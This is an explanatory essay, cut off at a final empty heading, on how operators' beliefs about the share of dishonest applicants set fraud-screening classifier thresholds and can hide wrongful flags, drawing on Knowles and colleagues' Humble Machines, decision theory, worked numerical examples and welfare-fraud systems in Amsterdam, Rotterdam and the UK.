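# Why beliefs about how many people are dishonest can hide a screening system's mistakes from those who run it

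## The claim that distrust hides its own mistakes

Government agencies, banks and employers use automated screening systems to help decide whom to trust with a benefit, a loan or a job. These systems sometimes mistake honest people for dishonest ones. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) argued that the people who build and run such a system can be badly placed to notice when it accuses too many people. If they already believe that a large share of applicants are dishonest, they will take a large number of accusations as a sign that the system is working. The four authors are Bran Knowles of Lancaster University, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz of the University at Albany, and John Richards and Kush Varshney of IBM Research.

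Suppose a benefits agency receives 9,000 claims in a month and its new system flags 3,000 of them as suspect. One official has long thought that about a third of claimants cheat, so he concludes that the system has found them. His colleague thinks that about one in twenty cheats. By her estimate, only 450 of the claims come from cheats, so at least 2,550 of the flags must have landed on honest people, and she wants someone to check the software before any letters go out. Neither official has opened a case file, so they disagree about the system only because they hold different beliefs about claimants.

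### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A screening system of this sort is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. It computes a score for each person from the information on record and flags those whose scores fall on one side of a threshold. The system treats the people it flags as untrustworthy and passes everyone else.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a classifier on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model computes the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a similar model that the city tried on welfare applications. It used 15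 features of an applicant's behaviour and characteristics and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. In both systems a person reviews flagged cases before any refusal, but being flagged is still a burden. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

The system can flag a trustworthy person, which is a wrongful flag, or pass an untrustworthy one, which is a missed case. Engineers normally call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but which is which depends on what they count as a positive. In fraud detection the positive is usually fraud. Lighthouse Reports follows that convention, as does FAU's *Busted! Engineers Revolutionize Fraud Detection with Machine Learning*, a university news item in which a false positive is a genuine case marked as fraud. Knowles and colleagues instead count a trustworthy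 person as the positive, so their "false positive" is a cheat whom the system trusted. A reader who misses this difference will mistake warnings about missed cases for warnings about wrongful flags, and vice versa.

| What happened | Term used here | Where fraud is the positive | Where trustworthiness is the positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system flags a trustworthy person | Wrongful flag | False positive | False negative |
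| The system passes an untrustworthy person | Missed case | False negative | False positive |

Rates need the same care, because their denominators differ. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, Amsterdam's original model flagged about 346, a flag rate (f) of roughly 35%. About 137 of those flags, or 40%, were wrongful. The wrongful-flag rate (w) is the share of applicants flagged among those who gave no cause for investigation, which was 26% of about 530 people. The remaining 470 or so did give cause, so the base rate (q) was 47%. The model caught about 209 of them, a detection rate (d) of 44%. These figures depend on a judgement, since the city was looking for applications "worthy" of investigation, a label that includes honest mistakes and that the city admitted was open to interpretation.

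The same model flagged 53% of applicants without Dutch nationality. Whether a figure like that alarms anyone depends on what they expected to see.

### The argument, step by step

In their 2022 paper, Knowles and colleagues ask why so much of the public distrusts AI. They answer that the people who own and tune AI systems distrust the public first. They claim that a system tuned with this distrust produces more wrongful flags, because its threshold sits where weak and irrelevant signals can tip the decision. They also claim that the system's makers are less likely to notice those wrongful flags. The paper gives this second claim only a few sentences. The claim can be set out as the following premises, though the paper does not present it that way.

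1. People look for faults in a system when its results surprise them.
2. A high flag rate surprises only someone who expects most of the people screened to be trustworthy.
3. Distrustful developers do not expect that.
4. So a high flag rate does not surprise distrustful developers, and they do not go looking for a fault.
5. If the high flag rate does come from a fault, such as a misplaced threshold, they miss it.

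The paper also makes the stronger claim that developers who think a vast number of claimants are scam artists will not only fail to look for mistakes but will also count the flags as validation of the system. The paper calls this reasoning circular. The first official in the invented case reasons this way. The reasoning needs a premise that is missing from the list, which is that a result that matches one's expectations is evidence that the instrument works.

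The word "only" makes the second premise too strong. A developer who thinks 20% of claimants cheat will still be surprised by a flag rate of 60%. Believing that cheating is widespread raises the flag rate needed to surprise someone, but only an extreme belief would rule out surprise altogether. Someone who thinks nearly all claimants are honest, meanwhile, may not be surprised by a flag rate of 35% if she knows that the developers set the threshold to catch almost every cheat, even though this meant many wrongful flags. Surprise depends on the flag rate a person expects, and so on her beliefs about the system as well as about people.

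Trust can also hide a system's mistakes in the same way. Officials who expect almost no fraud would see nothing odd about a broken system that flagged nobody. Knowles and colleagues write about distrust because they are concerned about the harm of wrongful flags.

### Do surprising results make people look for faults?

The first premise is about how people behave, and there is some evidence on it from outside screening. Zhang and Peng (2025), in *Inside Out*, describe a familiar habit among data analysts, who go back over their procedures when they get an unexpected result. They also point out that analysts seldom write down their expectations. If the developers of a screening system never recorded the flag rate they expected, nobody can establish later whether the actual rate should have worried them.

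Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this in a randomised experiment. They asked 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank to analyse data from an invented trial of a teaching programme. The accompanying notes explained that a test score of 99 meant the score was missing. The correct answer was an effect of about zero, but applicants who overlooked the meaning of the 99s got a badly wrong answer. All the applicants had first read the results of six earlier trials, all positive, and most predicted a positive effect. For one group, overlooking the 99s made the programme appear to help pupils, as expected, while for the other it made the programme appear to harm them.

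Among applicants who could run the analysis, 7.8% caught the mistake when it led to the expected answer. An unexpected answer raised detection by about 1.4 percentage points, or 18%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The comparison that Ferman and Finamor had planned in advance gave a similar figure, 1.0 points, but its margin of error was so wide that it shows little on its own. The 1.4-point estimate is more precise because it draws on a follow-up question that they decided to use only afterwards.

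The direction of the effect therefore fits the premise, but its size supports it less well. More than nine in ten applicants missed the mistake even when the answer should have surprised them. If developers are similar, the trusting official would usually overlook the fault too, and distrust would explain only a small part of the failure. Developers may well do better, since they work in teams and watch a system for months, while these were job applicants taking a test.

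*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) gives similar evidence from the six months Passi spent as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company. One project there aimed to predict which customers would cancel a service, but only about 30% of the customers whom the better model picked out canceled. Two business analysts nonetheless called the results useful within minutes of seeing them. Performance figures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody there inspected any customer accounts. The analysts were persuaded by a list of the factors that weighed most in the model, because those factors matched what they already watched for.

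The list was reassuring because it matched expectations, much as Knowles and colleagues suppose. But one analyst was surprised that a factor the business considered important was missing from the top ten, and asked why. The project manager did not treat the gap as a sign of error. He answered that the factor might have become less important because the company was already acting on it, and that explanation was enough to settle the question.

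The argument also holds only if surprise is the main reason people look for mistakes. An agency that rechecks a random sample of flags every month, however many there are, can find the fault regardless of what its staff believe about claimants.

### Belief or motive

A year later, the same four authors published a shorter treatment, *Humble AI*, in *Communications of the ACM* (Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues, 2023). It keeps the claim that developers respond too little to evidence of misrecognition, meaning the treatment of trustworthy people as untrustworthy. The earlier paper attributed this to developers' belief in a vast number of scam artists. *Humble AI* instead attributes it to their focus on reducing losses from misplaced trust, such as unpaid loans, which inclines them to read a high flag rate as proof that the model works rather than as a reason to retrain it or move the threshold.

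The 2022 paper defines distrust as an unwillingness to accept the losses that follow when a trusted person lets one down. A page later, it explains distrust's blindness to its own mistakes by a belief about how many people are dishonest. But a lender may think that 95% of applicants would repay and still set a severe threshold, because one default wipes out the profit on many good loans. She is distrustful by the paper's definition, yet she expects most people to be trustworthy, so the third premise is false of her. An account based on losses covers her case. *Humble Machines*, the poster by Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues that went with the 2022 paper, is closer to this account. It makes distrust the default where missed cases seem much worse than wrongful flags, and it leaves out the argument from belief.

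The claim has a belief version and a motive version. In the belief version, the official has a mistaken picture of claimants. If he saw a sound estimate that one in twenty cheats, 3,000 flags should start to trouble him. In the motive version, he may already know the true figure. He sees each flag as money saved, and the cost of a wrongful flag falls on other people rather than on his budget, so he has no reason to ask how many of the flags were right. A better estimate will not change what he does, but making his department answer for wrongful flags might.

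The threshold that minimises expected cost depends on the assumed share of untrustworthy people and on the relative cost of the two errors. Either an exaggerated belief about that share or a lopsided concern with losses therefore pushes the system towards flagging too many people, and then makes the result look normal.

It matters which version is true because the remedies differ. To test the belief version, a researcher would give developers different estimates of the base rate, show all of them the same high flag rate, and record who investigates. To test the motive version, the researcher would give every developer the same estimate but penalize some for missed cases and others for wrongful flags. The World Bank experiment comes closer to the first design, because Ferman and Finamor gave their applicants an expectation but no stake in whether the teaching programme worked. They conjecture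 that people may also go easy on errors that produce welcome results, but their experiment did not test this.

The 2022 paper and the 2023 article both argue from theory and illustrative cases, and neither reports an experiment on developers. The theory shows how a classifier's threshold shifts when beliefs or the weight given to each kind of error change, but not what developers notice. The cases, which include automated welfare decisions in Indiana and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, establish that systems wrongly accused people and seriously harmed them. To support the argument, accounts of them would also have to record what flag rate the developers expected and what they did when they saw the totals.

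The group later worked on remedies. In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), including Knowles, built a version of a hiring platform that shows recruiters how uncertain the software is about each candidate's rank. They discussed it for half a day with 30 recruiters, personnel specialists and policy makers. The researchers asked what the display revealed about recruitment and what participants liked and disliked about it, but not whether developers overlook faults in their own systems.

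## How the assumed share of dishonest people sets the threshold

Arithmetic mostly determines whether developers' distrust leads to more wrongful flags, though whether it makes them overlook those flags depends on how people behave. For the arithmetic, Knowles and colleagues use a standard rule from decision theory in their 2022 paper.

### The rule with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a system gives every claimant a score x, and high scores are more common among trustworthy people. T(x) is how common the score x is among trustworthy people, and U(x) is how common it is among untrustworthy people. The agency must either pass everyone with a given score or flag them all. Assume correct decisions do no harm.

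1. Untrustworthy people with score x make up q × U(x) of everyone screened. Trustworthy people with the same score make up (1 − q) × T(x).
2. If the agency passes them all, its errors are missed cases, and the expected cost is (cost of a missed case) × q × U(x).
3. If the agency flags them all, its errors are wrongful flags, and the expected cost is (cost of a wrongful flag) × (1 − q) × T(x).
4. The agency should pass them when the amount in step 2 is smaller than the amount in step 3. Rearranging that inequality gives the rule:

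> Pass if T(x) / U(x) > (cost of a missed case × q) / (cost of a wrongful flag × (1 − q))

The ratio T(x) / U(x), which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a score favours honesty. Nowak's lecture notes for engineers, *Introduction to Detection Theory* (2011), show why the rule also gives the lowest total cost. Each possible score adds either its cost of passing or its cost of flagging to the total, so choosing the smaller cost for every score minimises the total.

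The two officials who disagreed about 3,000 flags would also disagree about single claims. Suppose a claimant's score is ten times as common among cheats as among honest people, which gives a likelihood ratio (honest to dishonest) of 0.1, and both officials think the two errors equally bad. The first official believes that a third of claimants cheat, so he flags any claim with a ratio below (1/3) / (2/3), or 0.5, including this one. His colleague believes that one in twenty cheats, so her threshold is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. She agrees that the score is ten times as common among cheats, but she passes the claim because she thinks honest claimants outnumber cheats by nineteen to one.

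Software more often uses a second form of the same rule, which flags a person if the probability that he is untrustworthy, given his score, exceeds (cost of a wrongful flag) / (cost of a wrongful flag + cost of a missed case). This cut-off is 50% if the two costs are equal, and 1/11, or about 9%, if a missed case is ten times as costly as a wrongful flag. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can therefore be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. This version has no separate term for the base rate because the probability of dishonesty already includes it.

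### A formula printed upside down

The appendix to the 2022 paper prints the rule with the two costs swapped. Knowles and colleagues label untrustworthy people 0 and trustworthy people 1, and write c01 for the cost of a missed case and c10 for the cost of a wrongful flag. Under the printed rule, a person counts as trustworthy when the likelihood ratio exceeds (c10 × p0) / (c01 × p1), where p0 and p1 are the shares of untrustworthy and trustworthy people.

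Suppose 5% of people are untrustworthy, a wrongful flag does 1 unit of harm, and a missed case does 10. The printed equation gives a threshold of (1 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.95), or about 0.005, compared with 0.053 if both errors were equally harmful. The system would therefore require a tenth as much evidence of honesty when missed cases are ten times as harmful, although it should require more. Putting the two harm values in their correct places gives a threshold of (10 × 0.05) / (1 × 0.95), or about 0.53.

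The paper's figures and prose do not repeat the mistake. In the figures, the threshold moves towards flagging more people as missed cases become more costly, so the argument still holds. The mistake is probably in the notation. Nowak writes the decision first and the truth second, which makes c10 the cost of deciding 1 when the truth is 0, and in his notes an identical-looking formula is correct. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (2008), an earlier paper by Kush Varshney and Lav Varshney, uses c10 for the same error, and the formula is correct there too. The 2022 appendix may have kept the formula and reversed the subscripts. A developer who copied its equation into code would build a system that flagged fewer people as missed fraud became more costly.

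### A worked example

Suppose the scores of trustworthy people follow a normal curve centred on 2, and those of untrustworthy people a normal curve centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. The likelihood ratio at score x is e^(2x − 2). Taking logarithms turns the rule into a cut-off on the score itself, so the system passes anyone who scores above 1 + ½ ln(k), where k is the right-hand side of the rule.

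Suppose that 5% of people are untrustworthy and the two errors are equally bad. A developer who knows this rate gets k = 0.05 / 0.95 and a cut-off of −0.47, which is 2.47 standard deviations below the average trustworthy person. About 0.7% of trustworthy people score below it. A developer who assumes that half of all people are untrustworthy gets k = 1 and a cut-off of 1.00, and about 16% of trustworthy people score below that. The table gives the results for 10,000 people, of whom 9,500 are trustworthy. The last two rows give the results if a missed case is ten times as bad as a wrongful flag.

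| Cost of a missed case relative to a wrongful flag | Assumed base rate | Cut-off score | Wrongful-flag rate (w) | Detection rate (d) | Wrongful flags | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% (correct) | −0.47 | 0.7% | 32% | 64 | 341 |
| Equal | 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 84% | 1,507 | 79 |
| Ten times | 5% (correct) | 0.68 | 9.3% | 75% | 886 | 124 |
| Ten times | 50% | 2.15 | 56.0% | 98% | 5,321 | 8 |

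The system in the first row misses two thirds of the cheats, but it is still Bayes-optimal if a missed case and a wrongful flag are equally bad. Cheats are so rare here that any lower standard of proof would add more wrongful flags than correct ones. An agency that finds this intolerable is implicitly treating a missed case as worse than a wrongful flag, and the third row shows the results when that judgment is made explicit.

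A developer with accurate beliefs could also have set the threshold in the second row. At a true base rate of 5%, honest people outnumber cheats by nineteen to one, so treating a missed cheat as nineteen times as bad as a wrongly flagged honest person also gives k = 1. Someone who sees only the threshold therefore cannot tell whether it came from a mistaken belief about how many people cheat or from a stronger motive to avoid missing them.

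### Precaution, and whether it amplifies a wrong belief

Varshney and Varshney call it precautionary to treat a missed case as far worse than a wrongful flag, after the maxim "better safe than sorry". This setting is common and often sensible. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of doctors looking for tumours, who accept many false alarms because a missed cancer is far worse than further tests. The patients who go through a false alarm also gain from the caution, whereas a benefit claimant whom an agency wrongly suspects gains nothing from it.

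A widely used set of German credit records comes with assigned costs. In scikit-learn's example of tuning a threshold on these records, accepting a bad borrower costs the bank 5 and refusing a good one costs it 1. By the rule above, a bank with those costs should refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds one in six. Elkan explains the informal reasoning: the 5 stands for the lost principal and the 1 for the profit the bank forgoes. He objects that the two amounts are measured from different baselines, since refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever applied for it. Correcting the baseline would not change the decisions. Neither version includes the harm to the applicant of being refused.

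A wrong belief about the base rate leads to more trustworthy people being flagged only when the assumed rate is too high. Knowles and colleagues therefore put it too broadly when they state that incorrect beliefs about the base rate lead to more misrecognition. They add that very high costs of missed cases amplify the effect. If developers assumed a base rate of 1% when the true rate was 5%, with equal costs for both kinds of error, they would cut wrongful flags from 0.7% of trustworthy people to about 0.05%. They would also catch only 10% of cheats, down from 32%. Varshney and Varshney prove that a wrong base rate raises the total expected cost whether it is too high or too low.

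Giving missed cases more weight than wrongful flags increases the damage from a false belief in absolute terms, as the paper claims, but reduces it as a ratio. When the two errors are weighted equally, assuming that 50% of people are dishonest instead of 5% raises the wrongful-flag rate by 15 percentage points, which harms 1,443 more honest people per 10,000 screened. When missed cases are weighted ten times as heavily, the same false belief raises the rate by 47 points and harms 4,435 more. However, it multiplies wrongful flags by about 24 with equal weights and by only 6 with the heavier weight, because a system that weights missed cases so heavily already flags many honest people when it assumes the correct 5%.

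Both measurements reflect the same movement of the threshold. The rule multiplies the base-rate odds by the relative weight given to the two kinds of error, so their logarithms add. Replacing 5% with 50% therefore raises the cut-off by 1.47 points of score, whatever the weights are. The additional honest people flagged are those whose scores lie between the old and new cut-offs. When the two errors count equally, this range lies in the thin lower tail of honest scores. When a missed case counts ten times as much as a wrongful flag, the range extends into the middle, where honest scores are most concentrated. Even the percentage-point version of the claim holds only up to a limit. In this example, the gap is widest, at about 54 points, when a missed case counts about 32 times as much as a wrongful flag. At a thousand to one, the system flags 84% of honest people with the correct base rate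 and 99% with the false one, a gap of about 16 points.

Knowles and colleagues write that high costs push the threshold into the tails of the two curves, where the data are less informative. In the table's last row the threshold is 2.15, deep in the tail for untrustworthy people but almost at the peak for trustworthy ones. That score is ten times as likely among honest people as among dishonest ones, so it is not weak evidence. But the number of honest people close to the threshold is about 21 times as great at 2.15 as at −0.47, and for someone so close, a missing signature on a form can decide the outcome. The worry about trivial signals is therefore sound, though in this example the problem comes from the number of honest people near the threshold.

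### Ignoring the base rate, getting it wrong, and making it too coarse

People can err by exaggerating the base rate or by ignoring it altogether. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) opens with a puzzle about a hit-and-run by a cab in a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was Green is only 41%, because there are so many Blue cabs that mistaken reports of Green would outnumber correct ones. Across three studies with 147 participants, the median and most common answers were both 80%.

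That answer would be right if half the cabs were Green, so someone who ignores the base rate behaves like someone who assumes 50%. The second and fourth rows of the table show what this does to honest people when the true figure is 5%. Bar-Hillel cites Lykken's 1975 warning about companies that used polygraphs on their staff. Even a highly accurate test is very likely to lead to false accusations when an employer tests the whole workforce and only a fraction are guilty.

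Neglecting the base rate is easy to confuse with distrust, but it has a different cause. A suspicious official uses a base rate, but a false one. A sound estimate would help that official more than it would help someone who thinks base rates have no bearing on the individual case. In an experiment by Lyon and Slovic that Bar-Hillel describes, half the participants chose the statement that only the witness's reliability mattered, although the correct statement was among the options. Bar-Hillel found that people do use a base rate when they can see it as causally connected to the case. Neglect can also benefit the people being screened. If 80% of applicants for a scheme really were cheats, officials who ignored that fact would be too lenient.

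A base rate can also be correct on average but wrong for nearly everyone. Suppose that two equally large groups apply for a benefit, that 1% of one group and 9% of the other are dishonest, and that a missed case does ten times as much harm as a wrongful flag. An agency that uses the overall figure of 5% for everybody will wrongly flag 9.3% of the honest people in each group. If it used each group's own figure, it would wrongly flag 1.6% of honest people in the first group and 15.7% in the second. The overall figure therefore brings a good deal of needless suspicion on the first group. Using separate figures would reduce the total expected harm, but more honest people in the second group would be flagged because of other members' dishonesty. The rule is based only on total harm, so it cannot settle whether that is fair.

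Varshney and Varshney work out the mathematics of such coarse base rates, which they call quantized priors. A prior is a probability held before seeing the evidence. Their main example is a referee who decides whether a player has committed a foul. Players foul at different rates, but the referee can keep only a few types of player in mind and uses one rate for each type. The referee makes better decisions with more types, and in their simulations, going from one type to two improves decisions greatly.

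They then suppose that a referee mostly meets people of his own race and so distinguishes more types among them. His base rates for players of another race will be coarser, and he will make worse errors about those players, even if both groups foul equally often. Those errors could as easily be missed fouls as wrongful calls. In the simplest version of the model, he calls more fouls on the less familiar group only if he has a precautionary attitude, meaning that he thinks missing a foul is worse than calling one wrongly.

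The 2022 paper supports its amplification claim by citing a later article from this line of work, *Decision Making With Quantized Priors Leads to Discrimination* (2017), which offers the model as an explanation of racial disparities other than prejudice or real differences between groups. The evidence for the model is indirect. Studies of basketball referees, vehicle searches and hiring have found the predicted pattern. Varshney and Varshney acknowledge that such studies do not record who actually fouled, and infer that referees are precautionary because the model cannot otherwise reproduce the pattern, but prejudice could also produce it.

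### Systems in which nobody entered a base rate

If we run the rule backwards, any threshold implies some combination of a share of dishonest people and a weighting of the two kinds of error by harm. This is true even when the system contains no figure for that share, as many developers could fairly say of a model they trained on old cases to produce scores. Ordinary design choices supply the combination whether or not anyone thinks about it.

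An assumed share of dishonest people most often enters a screening system through its training data. Because fraud is rare, a model that passes everybody can be 95% or 99% accurate, so developers often rebalance the data by discarding honest cases or duplicating fraudulent ones until the two are equal in number. The model then learns from a population in which half the people cheat. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of rebalancing on medical data, using records of 3,369 women with tumours, 20% of them malignant. They tested the models on women held back from training. With the original data and a 50% cut-off, the models raised a false alarm for 4% of the women with benign tumours and detected about 30% of the malignant ones. After rebalancing, false alarms rose to between 22% and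 26%, and detection to between 69% and 75%.

The rebalanced models were no better at telling the two groups apart. The researchers got similar results by leaving the data unchanged and lowering the threshold to 19%, roughly the share of malignant tumours, so rebalancing had acted as a hidden change of threshold. It had also made the models' stated probabilities of malignancy far too high.

Developers who know how they rebalanced their training data can correct for it, at least in theory. Elkan gives a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another, provided that nothing else about the two populations differs. If a model trained on half-fraudulent data gives a claimant a 90% probability of fraud, and only 5% of real claimants cheat, the corrected probability is 32%. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on a popular rebalancing technique, reports that in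 simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), such corrections could not always repair the probabilities. The review also found that none of the 71 empirical studies it examined had reported whether predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies.

Training data can have an unrepresentative mix of honest and dishonest people even when nobody has deliberately rebalanced it. Rotterdam trained a welfare fraud model on 12,707 past investigations and used it to score roughly 30,000 recipients, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. If investigators had chosen those past cases because something already looked wrong, cheats would be more common in the records than among all recipients, and the model's scores would reflect that higher rate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city automatically opened investigations into thousands of people with high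 scores. A system that retrains on the cases it flagged can repeat the error in each round.

Software settings can also amount to assuming a base rate of 50%. One option in scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression* does this by weighting each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. If 5% of past cases were fraudulent, each of them then counts as much as nineteen honest ones. The library's standard prediction function has a fixed cut-off of 50%, and its tool for finding a better one maximises "balanced accuracy" by default. That measure averages the share of cheats caught and the share of honest people passed, so the two groups get equal weight whatever their sizes. In the worked example, maximising it would lead to the cut-off of 1.00, which wrongly flags 16% of honest people. scikit-learn's guide does include a warning to pick a measure that suits the user's purpose.

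A cut-off chosen by hand also rests on an assumption. Amsterdam's cut-off of 0.56 would imply a fairly mild view, that a wrongful flag is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case, but only if a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that the application deserves investigation. Whether it does depends on the mix of cases in the training data.

The minimax rule is meant for people who do not know the base rate, but using it amounts to assuming one. The rule picks the threshold whose worst-case expected cost, across every possible base rate, is lowest. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) explains that this threshold is the one that would be optimal at the base rate where even a well-tuned system has its highest expected cost. In the worked example with equal costs, that base rate is 50%.

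The objection is stronger where workload sets the threshold. Suppose an agency can investigate 1,000 of its 10,000 claimants and takes those with the lowest scores. In the worked example, it would investigate about 650 honest people and 350 cheats. It could have reached the same threshold by believing that 27% of claimants cheat and treating the two errors as equally bad, or by knowing that 5% cheat and treating a missed case as about seven times as bad as investigating an honest person. The manager who set the number may hold neither view and may have just counted her investigators. An agency can therefore treat claimants as though a quarter of them were dishonest when nobody on its staff thinks so. Because the quota fixes the flag rate in advance, that rate won't surprise anyone either.

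## When a large number of accusations counts for or against a system

Unless a quota fixes the flag rate, it depends on both how many applicants are dishonest and how well the system tells them from honest ones. An operator usually sees the flag rate but is unsure of these two factors.

### One number and three unknowns

The flag rate (f) adds correct flags to wrongful ones, so it follows from the base rate (q), the detection rate (d) and the wrongful-flag rate (w):

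> f = q × d + (1 − q) × w

Amsterdam's original model illustrates the identity. Its figures give 47% × 44% + 53% × 26%, or 34.5%, which differs from the actual 34.6% only because of rounding. An operator who knows only that f is about 35% cannot work out the other three numbers, because many combinations produce the same total.

Epidemiologists have long had this problem with screening tests for disease, which also flag people. In *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) explain that a single test leaves three unknowns and only one independent piece of data, the number of positives. A second test on the same people helps but is still not enough, because there are then five unknowns and three independent counts. They use a survey of 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Stool examinations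 found a parasite in 24.7% of them, while a blood test for the same parasite was positive in 77.2%.

Neither figure was the share of people infected. A stool examination is positive only if someone sees the parasite under a microscope, so it rarely gives a positive result for a healthy person but misses many infections. The blood test also reacts to other infections and to past infections that have been cured. Joseph and colleagues combined both sets of results with experts' estimates of each test's accuracy, and estimated that 76% were infected, with a plausible range from 52% to 91%. A clinic that used only the microscope and assumed its count was correct would have believed that a quarter were infected.

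A flag rate f limits what the detection rate d and the wrongful-flag rate w can be, because it is a weighted average of the two and must lie between them. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the example of a test that is positive for 30% of people. If it is positive for fewer than 30% of the healthy, it must detect at least 30% of the sick. By the same reasoning, a system that flags 32.5% of claimants and does better than chance has a wrongful-flag rate of at most 32.5%. This limit is weak, since the share of flags that are wrongful could still be anywhere from zero to nearly all.

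An upper limit on the base rate is much more useful. Even if the system catches every cheat, any flags beyond the number of cheats must be wrongful, so w is at least (f − q) / (1 − q). With a flag rate of 32.5% and a base rate of 5%, the system must flag at least 29% of honest people, whatever its detection rate. The official who counted at least 2,550 wrongful flags among 3,000 used this reasoning. But the conclusion depends on the 5% being correct, and someone who believes that a third of claimants cheat gets a minimum of zero from the same formula.

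### Thirteen flags, two conclusions

Suppose a system is either sound or faulty. A sound system flags 80% of dishonest claimants and 2% of honest ones. A faulty system also flags 80% of dishonest claimants, but it flags 30% of honest ones, perhaps because it misreads a form that many of them submit. Suppose also that the system is in fact faulty and 5% of claimants are dishonest. It then flags 5% × 80% + 95% × 30%, or 32.5%, of all claimants.

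Two operators look at the first 40 cases and see that the system flagged 13. Both know the error rates of a sound system and a faulty one, and both start out thinking they are equally likely to be running either. The suspicious operator assumes that 40% of claimants cheat, while the trusting operator assumes, correctly, that 5% do.

| Operator | Assumed base rate | Expected flag rate if sound | Expected flag rate if faulty | Odds after 13 flags in 40 cases |
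|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 40% | 33.2% | 50.0% | About 12 to 1 that the system is sound |
| Trusting | 5% | 5.9% | 32.5% | About 550,000 to 1 that the system is faulty |

The odds come from comparing how probable the 13 flags and 27 passes are under each hypothesis. For the suspicious operator, the calculation is (0.332 / 0.5)^13 × (0.668 / 0.5)^27, which is about 12. He now also believes that about 96% of the flags are correct, as they would be if the system were sound and 40% of people cheated, but the true figure is 12%.

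Collecting more cases makes his error worse. If he sees flags in the same proportion, 130 in 400 cases, his odds that the system is sound rise to about 70 billion to one. Because he has treated the 40% as certain, the data can change only his belief about the system.

His mistake depends partly on a coincidence, since a sound system with his assumed base rate would flag almost exactly as many people as the faulty system does with the true one. But distrust makes faults harder to detect even without that coincidence. In the identity, w is multiplied by 1 − q, so the more cheats an operator assumes, the less a rise in wrongful flags changes the total he expects. The fault adds 27 percentage points to the flag rate the trusting operator expects and 17 points to the suspicious operator's. For someone who assumed that 90% of claimants cheat, it would add less than 3. Joseph and colleagues make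 the same point about disease. Where most people are ill, test results provide little information about how the test performs on healthy people.

If the system flagged 17 or more people out of 40, even the suspicious operator would think a fault more likely than not, and at 20 flags he would put the odds of a fault at 11 to 1. With six or fewer flags, both operators would think the system was probably sound. They draw opposite conclusions only from counts between 7 and 16, but that range is wide. At the true base rate, the system would have to flag about 40% of honest people before 17 flags in 40 became a typical result.

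A more distrustful operator, who assumed that 80% of claimants cheat, would expect about 26 flags from a sound system and would be surprised to see only 13. He would probably suspect the wrong fault, that the system was failing to catch cheats, and if he made it stricter in response, he would add to the wrongful flags.

### When the flag rate should correct the belief

An operator who knows the system's error rates can rearrange the identity and solve for the base rate:

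> q = (f − w) / (d − w)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is and supplied the adjustment. If the suspicious operator knew the faulty system's true rates, he would get (32.5 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 5%, and would have to give up his belief that 40% of claimants cheat. If he wrongly used the sound system's rates, he would get (32.5 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 39%, which would seem to confirm his belief. His distrust can therefore hide the system's faults from him only if he is uncertain or mistaken about its error rates. Knowles and colleagues leave out this condition when they describe how distrust hides misrecognition.

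The condition matters because it puts the paper's claim about thresholds in tension with its claim about blindness. In the earlier worked example, the developer assumed a base rate of 50% instead of 5% and weighted both kinds of error equally. His system flagged 84% of cheats and 16% of honest people, so he should expect to see half of all applicants flagged. It actually flags 19%, much less than he predicted, even though it wrongly flags far too many people.

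A developer whose only mistake is to assume too many cheats will see a lower flag rate than he expects, because the expected rate, w + q × (d − w), rises with q whenever d is greater than w. He could then correct his mistake by applying the estimator to his 19% flag rate, which gives the right base rate of 5%. A high flag rate would reassure him only if something else had gone wrong. The system may be performing worse than he thinks, as in the two-operator example, or he may never have worked out what flag rate to expect.

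The official who was satisfied with 3,000 flags among 9,000 claims compared the flag rate directly with his assumed base rate. The flag rate equals the base rate only if there are as many wrongful flags as missed cases, and he had no reason to think there were.

In two online studies, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, showed participants beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box and asked which of two boxes it was. Participants gave more weight to beads that contradicted their current belief than to beads that supported it, while the suspicious operator does the opposite. But the researchers had told participants the mix of colours in each box, so participants had no reason to doubt the source. The experiment therefore resembles screening with known error rates, where the flag count ought to correct a mistaken belief.

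### How well an operator has to know the error rates

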